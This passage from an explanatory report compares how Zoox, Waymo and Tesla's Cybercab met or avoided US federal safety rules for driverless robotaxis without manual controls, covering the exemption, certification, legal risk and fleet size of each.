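Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Roy that he saw no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab could comply. On the public evidence, he seems right if the car has no foot control. That is less certain if the control is removable, because nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA knows whether the car has such a control or how it works.

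### Does the Zoox decision help Tesla?

Reports of Zoox's exemption disagreed about what it meant for Tesla. Levin wrote that Tesla would need similar approval for the Cybercab, but Axios argued that the decision strengthened Tesla's case for going without approval.

Axios relied on a passage about driving software in the grant notice, where NHTSA wrote that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding whether to grant an exemption. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft, told Axios that this "removes any question" about the performance of Tesla's driving system and so helps the company certify the car itself. Critics have long attacked Tesla's choice to rely on cameras when other companies also use lidar and radar.

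Grant is right that the federal standards don't test how well the software drives, but the obstacle to certifying the Cybercab was its missing equipment, not its software. The Zoox decision weakens Tesla's position on that point, because NHTSA treated the lack of a brake pedal as a departure from the standards that required an exemption. Tesla now has to explain why a rule that applied to Zoox's robotaxi in July did not apply to the Cybercab in September.

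The passage would help Tesla more if Tesla applied for an exemption, because opponents would find it harder to make the case about its cameras. Even then, NHTSA could consider how the cars drove in judging the public interest, and could limit where they ran.

Levin's statement therefore fits the law as NHTSA interprets it, and Axios correctly predicted that Tesla would not ask for an exemption. The confusion arises because a company can put a car into service before it is settled whether the car needs one. Tesla could launch the Cybercab without NHTSA's agreement, even though it may turn out to have needed an exemption.

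### Paying passengers in the Cybercab

According to Roy, Tesla executives described pricing plans at the Austin launch but did not say whether the company had started charging. WardsAuto later reported that Tesla was charging for Cybercab rides there, and MotorTrend published example prices. The Cybercab was therefore very likely carrying paying passengers by December 2026, at least in Austin. If Tesla began charging after September 3, Zoox's lead was a little longer than 24 days.

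Tesla extended the Cybercab to Dallas in November. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Tesla's robotaxi services in six other cities in Texas and Florida still use the Model Y. Its Bay Area service also uses the Model Y, with human drivers supervising the cars. California also requires automated vehicles to meet the federal standards, so a finding that the Cybercab doesn't meet them would be a serious obstacle there.

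Texas had 1,107 registered Cybercabs by late November, 285 of them added in a single day, according to Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. Riders had recorded seeing 518. The number in daily service could be between those figures or below both, because some registered cars may be waiting in depots and some that riders saw in September may no longer be running.

Tesla has much less driverless experience than its fleet size suggests. Its robotaxis had driven about a million miles without human supervision by September, over 200 million fewer than Waymo's had, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Zoox had reported more than three million miles on public roads. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told shareholders in July that the service had recorded "zero notable incidents", but this can't be compared with crash rates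 without a definition of "notable".

### The three routes compared

None of the companies publishes what its regulatory route has cost, so the table describes the main costs without putting a figure on them.

| | Zoox | Waymo | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal route | Exemption from parts of eight standards | Ordinary certification of cars with manual controls | Certification of a car without fixed manual controls |
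| Time | Eleven months from application to exemption; four years from certification to first fare | No wait for an exemption | No wait before launch; investigation still open in early December |
| Main cost | Nearly a year of free public rides, regular reports and limits on operation | Controls that passengers don't need, and a cabin designed around them | Legal defence, and possibly the loss or rebuilding of the fleet |
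| Scale | 105 robotaxis in July 2026 | About 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October 2026 | 1,107 registered in Texas in late November 2026 |
| Limit on numbers | 2,500 a year | None under federal law | None if the certification is valid |
| Legal risk | Moderate: NHTSA can narrow or suspend the service | Low for equipment; defect cases and state restrictions remain | High: NHTSA may find that the cars don't comply |

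Waymo's route looks best in nearly every respect for a company willing to keep the steering wheel. Regulators can still act against Waymo over bad driving, as California did with its freeway order, but Waymo can improve its driving with software, and no regulator is asking it to prove that its cars are legal.

Going without an exemption has so far saved Tesla time more than it has allowed extra vehicles. An exemption's annual cap would easily have covered every Cybercab on the Texas register, but it would matter once Tesla ran its factory at full capacity. Tesla says the Austin plant can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, a rate that could use up a year's allowance in a little over a week.

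Tesla also wants to sell the car to the public for less than $30,000 and aims to deliver the first ones by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). Zoox's exemption forbids such sales. NHTSA might have given Tesla different terms, but the agency's usual controls, such as monthly reports and an order to stop the whole fleet, would have been much harder to apply to privately owned cars.

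Tesla risks a recall that software can't fix. If NHTSA makes a final decision that the Cybercab fails Standard No. 135, Tesla would have to add a foot control, get an exemption or take the cars out of service. It could also ask NHTSA to excuse it from a recall by arguing that the missing pedal is inconsequential to safety. That might work for cars already built, but it would not make it legal to build more.

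Tesla would find it harder than Zoox to claim an honest mistake. The Safety Act forbids a manufacturer to certify a car if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. By the time Tesla launched the Cybercab, the dispute with Zoox had made NHTSA's view of the brake pedal well known. In Tesla's favour, Moravy says the company was "open and honest" with NHTSA for years about its plans, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

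The dispute could last long enough for the rules to change. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon told Roy that regulators might take years to resolve it while Tesla kept operating. Former NHTSA officials said the dispute could end up in court, where the agency has sometimes lost. A judge would no longer have to defer to NHTSA's reading, though that helps Tesla only if the words "foot control" are ambiguous.

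NHTSA says it has begun eight rulemakings and hopes to finish the critical updates "in the coming months". The new rules would not make Cybercabs built before them compliant, because a car has to meet the standards in force when it is built. But NHTSA would have much less reason to pursue Tesla over a missing pedal after deciding that such cars don't need one. Tesla is therefore relying partly on its interpretation of the law and partly on the new rules arriving soon.

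If that bet succeeds, asking permission will have left Zoox with the cap and federal supervision of its driving, while a competitor with a similar legal problem avoided both. But it is too early to call Tesla's route better, since Zoox also used its vehicle for more than two years under a certification that it eventually had to withdraw.

### Explaining Zoox's lead

Zoox was first partly because it designed its robotaxi without manual controls and had it ready early. The robotaxi was on public roads by February 2023, while Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in 2024 and did not start volume production until April 2026. But design alone does not explain Zoox's lead, because GM's similar Cruise Origin never got permission for commercial use.

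Zoox's early conflict with NHTSA may have helped indirectly. By certifying the vehicle in 2022, the company got it onto public roads without waiting for an exemption, and by 2025 it had a working fleet and a strong reason to apply quickly. After its 2024 inspection, NHTSA also knew roughly what an exemption would have to cover.

However, the dispute did not give Zoox the right to charge fares, and NHTSA still needed months of further answers after the company applied. If Zoox had asked for a commercial exemption in 2022, it might have waited as long as GM did. The dispute probably did more to keep Zoox's programme going than to speed up the decision.

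NHTSA's 2025 policy change explains the timing much better. The demonstration exemption kept Zoox's vehicles on the road, and adjustable terms allowed a quicker decision on paid service. The agency had gone years without deciding any application for a passenger vehicle, but it decided Zoox's in eleven months. Zoox probably could not have charged its first fare in August 2026 under the old approach.

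The new policy was open to every company, so it doesn't explain why Zoox benefited first. HOLON applied for an exemption for its automated bus a year before Zoox applied, and was still waiting for a decision when Zoox received one. HOLON's incomplete file had slowed its case. Zoox's fleet on American roads may also have made its application easier to judge or more urgent, although two applications are too few to tell.

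Almost the only reason Waymo didn't get an exemption first is that it didn't need one. It could have applied years ago, with far more money and driving experience than most applicants, but an exemption would only have let it change the cabin. GM and Ford did need exemptions, but they dropped out before NHTSA decided. By the time the agency was ready to move faster, Zoox had few competitors for an exemption.

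Tesla came after Zoox mostly because of its production schedule. Tesla had decided that it needed no exemption, so its launch date did not depend on how quickly NHTSA acted. If it had been ready to charge for Cybercab rides in July instead of September, it would have beaten Zoox, even though Zoox had spent four years dealing with the regulator. Zoox would then have been the first company to charge for such rides with a federal exemption, a narrower claim that depends less on timing.

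The exemption may give Zoox less advantage than critics fear. Reason, a libertarian magazine, warned that as the only holder of a commercial exemption Zoox had "all the advantages of incumbency" and might gain too much influence over NHTSA, citing the agency's promise of oversight that would "evolve as Zoox's technology advances". That phrase describes the terms of Zoox's own exemption, not the standards for other companies. Zoox will have a chance to influence those standards, but so will Waymo, which has roughly forty times as many vehicles and no exemption that the agency could withdraw.
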